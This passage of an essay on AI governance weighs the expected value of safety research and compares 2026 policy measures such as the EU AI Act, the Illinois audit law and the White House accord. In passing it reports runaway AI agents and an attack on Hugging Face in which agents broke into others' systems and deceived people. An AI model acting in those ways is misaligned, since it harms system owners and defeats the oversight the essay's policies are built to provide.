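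The threshold rises again if the research might not help. If it has only a 10% chance of helping, it must lower the risk by 12 in a million when it does. It might also do harm. Alignment researchers helped to develop the technique of training models on people's ratings, which made chatbots much better products and so probably sped up the race to build them. If the foundation sees a 10% chance that the research helps and a 5% chance that it backfires by the same amount, the required effect doubles to 24 in a million. If the research is more likely to backfire than to help, no effect is large enough to meet the threshold.

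### When tiny chances decide everything

A threshold of one in a trillion should make the foundation uneasy. Bostrom once imagined a mugger who has forgotten his gun and makes his victim an offer instead. In one version of the story, he promises to use magic to save a million billion lives if she hands over her wallet. She thinks there is one chance in a trillion that he is telling the truth. The expected benefit is still 1,000 lives, far more than the money in her wallet could save elsewhere, but hardly anyone thinks she should pay.

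Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for the view that she should pay. It holds that any chance of a prize, however small, can outweigh any certain good if the prize is big enough. The objection is that a fanatic will always neglect sick people who certainly exist in favour of whoever tells the most extravagant story about the future.

The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that avoiding fanaticism also has unwelcome consequences. A donor might, for example, give up a certainty of saving 10,000 lives for a 99% chance of saving 10 million. She could then make further swaps, each multiplying the number of lives by 1,000 and her chance of saving them by 0.99. Each swap looks like an improvement, but after about 1,400 of them her chance of saving anybody is below one in a million. If she thinks the last bet is worse than saving the original 10,000 lives, she has to say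 which swap was the mistake or accept that a long series of improvements can make things worse.

She could ignore all chances below some cut-off. She could then dismiss the mugger, but she could dismiss AI risk only if it is tiny. The median answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers were 5% and 10%, much higher than the chance of the house fires that people insure against.

A critic can object that the grant changes the 5% chance of disaster by perhaps a millionth, but most contributions to anything large are similarly small, such as one lorry-load of earth for a flood bank. If all the work on AI safety reduced the risk from 5% to 4%, it would save an expected 82 million lives among people already born. A government deciding whether to support that work would not be relying on a tiny chance, and it wouldn't need to count future people. The objection still fully applies to someone who thinks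 the risk is one in a trillion and still wants the funding.

### Three programmes

The critics of existing systems want laws that make it harder to ignore people. Chiang's complaint about antitrust is one example. Stricter liability would raise the expected penalty that DuPont's executives compared with the cost of an incinerator, and stronger labour law could let workers bargain over how their employer uses AI. Welfare law could require officials to obtain payslips before they demand money, and let people appeal to someone who can change the decision, an option Davies's airline passenger lacked. Colorado passed a law of this type in 2024. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the Colorado law covers AI used in decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance and education, whatever the size of the model.

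Rationalists mostly want alignment research, limits on the computing power used to train a model, and an international agreement so that no country gains by ignoring the limits. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, which more than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. The signatories would lift the prohibition only after there is broad scientific agreement that the work can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The second condition is about who decides, so critics of corporate power could support it without believing in superintelligence.

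Those who see a single problem want to protect people's influence over the economy and the state. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring that influence to detect any decline, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI's ownership of assets and taxing the revenue it generates. A country could also give workers shares in its companies while they can still put pressure on those companies by striking, or reserve jobs such as judge and police officer for people. These measures have drawbacks. A country that keeps human judges, for example, may have slower courts than its neighbour, so this programme also works better if countries agree on it.

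### What companies agreed to in 2026

Four developments in 2026 show how far governments and companies had moved towards these priorities. The table gives the legal status of each at the end of the year.

| | Legal force | What companies must do | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July | None | Nothing | None |
| White House accord, September | None | Nothing, though they promised audits and board oversight | None |
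| EU rules on general-purpose models | Enforceable since August | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Illinois audit law | In force from 2027, audits from 2028 | Publish a safety plan, have it audited every year, report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" within a day of its publication (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The letter addresses the rationalists' worry about AI that speeds up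 its own development. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which, as on the fish farmers' lake, each side does better by carrying on whatever the others do. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but this committed them to little, because the signatories asked only for the ability to slow down.

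Two months later six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies are to watch for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and make sure their models don't break into other people's systems, which was the problem at Hugging Face. The accord doesn't specify a common auditor or a testing method. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and said they would "aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January. Missing these dates breaks no law, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)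 notes that the president called the approach "self-policing".

Since 2 August the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act against the same companies. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a risk and, in serious cases, ask for a model's withdrawal from the market, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over frontier AI. The rules also serve more than one view, since the large-scale risks that companies must address include loss of control as well as manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

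The office has used its powers gently so far. The European Commission (2026) says it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes the first formal requests, which the office sent on 24 August. On 6 November it put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their runaway agents. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, admitting that her staff had learned of some incidents from the press, although companies have to report them. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) reports that lawyers also dispute whether the law covers these incidents at all.

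The EU postponed the same law's rules for "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, credit and welfare benefits, until December 2027, sixteen months after enforcement began for the most powerful models. These rules are the most relevant to harms like the Robodebt scandal, so the delay suggests that the EU gave present harms lower priority. A ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent points the other way. It took effect on 2 December 2026, and its maximum fine is 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for the makers of general-purpose models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

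Illinois chose much smaller penalties. Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue must spend $5 million on an audit. Skipping it risks a penalty of $1 million the first time and $3 million the next. A company that reasons as DuPont did would skip the audit even if it were certain to be caught, unless it feared for its reputation or expected the state to count several violations at once. The EU could fine the same company up to $600 million, so a $5 million safety measure pays for itself if the chance of that fine is above about 0.8%.

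### Measures that serve more than one view

Independent audits appeal to people who agree on little else. Rationalists want someone outside an AI company to check whether its models deceive their makers. Critics of corporations want an outsider to see the kind of documents that DuPont kept to itself. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, which is about catastrophes, he supported it with a complaint about externalities, warning against letting a few companies "push the costs and detriment onto ordinary people" (WTOP News, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026).

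The audit is narrower than that. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a company has met the law's requirements on its safety plan. But the company writes the plan and can set its own thresholds for danger. It also chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that a draft federal bill would have the government license and oversee the auditors. Companies have also shown that they can get rid of audit requirements. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, which disappeared during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced.

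Incident reports would help everyone who needs to know what AI systems are doing, but how much they help depends on what counts as an incident. The Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident. A scheme like Robodebt, which spreads its harm over many separate letters, would not qualify, and neither would gradual disempowerment. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not count as a loss of control either, because the law requires a death or an injury, though lawyers could argue that the agents' deception made it reportable. Companies must report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). But the state exempts the reports from its freedom of information law and will publish only anonymised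 totals, so journalists can't use them as they used the Dutch tax authority's documents.

Whistleblowers can fill some of this gap. In an earlier open letter reported by TIME, current and former employees of AI companies argued that they were almost the only people who could hold the companies to account, because governments could not demand much information. Illinois now forbids companies to punish employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, but it protects only staff whose work concerns safety incidents, so a contractor who sees a hiring program reject qualified women is not protected. The EU's reporting tool is open to anyone who works with an AI provider and covers any violation of the AI Act.

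Critics of corporations and rationalists disagree about how much liability can do. For the critics it is perhaps the best tool, since a lawsuit by one farming family exposed DuPont. Only the attorney general can enforce the new Illinois law, however, so a family in that position would have to sue under an older one. Rationalists think liability works only when the harm is small enough for the company to pay for. A company worth $300 billion that risks doing $1 trillion of damage can ignore the last $700 billion, because it would already be bankrupt, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Rationalists therefore need rules that apply before the harm happens.

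### Where the programmes conflict

The hardest choice is whether to let only a few companies develop the most powerful AI. Suppose each developer has an independent 1% chance per year of releasing something catastrophic. With three developers the yearly risk is about 3%, and with 300 it is about 95%. Inspectors can also visit three companies more easily than 300. This is the reasoning behind limits on training, but such limits would leave three companies with enormous power and government approval, which critics of corporations will object to.

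AI companies argued about open-weights models in July 2026. Developers of these models publish the parameters so that anyone can run them. Willison describes an open letter in favour of them, which Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic warned of cyber and biological attacks and of authoritarian governments, though it said it had never asked for a ban. Publishing a model stops its maker from controlling who may use it, but it also leaves regulators unable to recall it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that everyone will have today's best capabilities within months anyway, restricting them to a few organisations gains little time and considerably reduces competition.

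For people who fear gradual disempowerment, neither concentrating control of powerful AI nor spreading it widely solves the problem. A few owners could stop needing everyone else, but spreading AI among thousands of competing firms produces the race to automate described in Critch's story.

Antitrust law also conflicts with efforts to slow AI development. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to train smaller models next year, a prosecutor could reasonably call it a cartel, since competitors who agree to limit what they produce usually do so to raise prices. A government could exempt an agreement made for safety, but its officials would then have to find out whether the companies were using the exemption to protect people or profits. They would need access to the companies' documents and the power to cancel the deal.
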